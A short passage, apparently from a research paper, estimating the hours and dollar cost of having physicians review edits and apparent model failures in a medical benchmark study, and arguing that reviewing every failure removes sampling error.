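Expert review is moderately expensive. If two experts each spend five minutes on an edit, as the medical students in MedPerturb did on each text, 196 edits take about 33 hours. At the $200 an hour that Gourabathina and colleagues paid US physicians, 196 edits would cost about $6,500 and 1,225 edits about $41,000. With a strong model, researchers can review every apparent failure instead of a sample. Reviewing all 137 of the better model's failures would take about 23 hours of expert time and leave no sampling error in the number of real mistakes.
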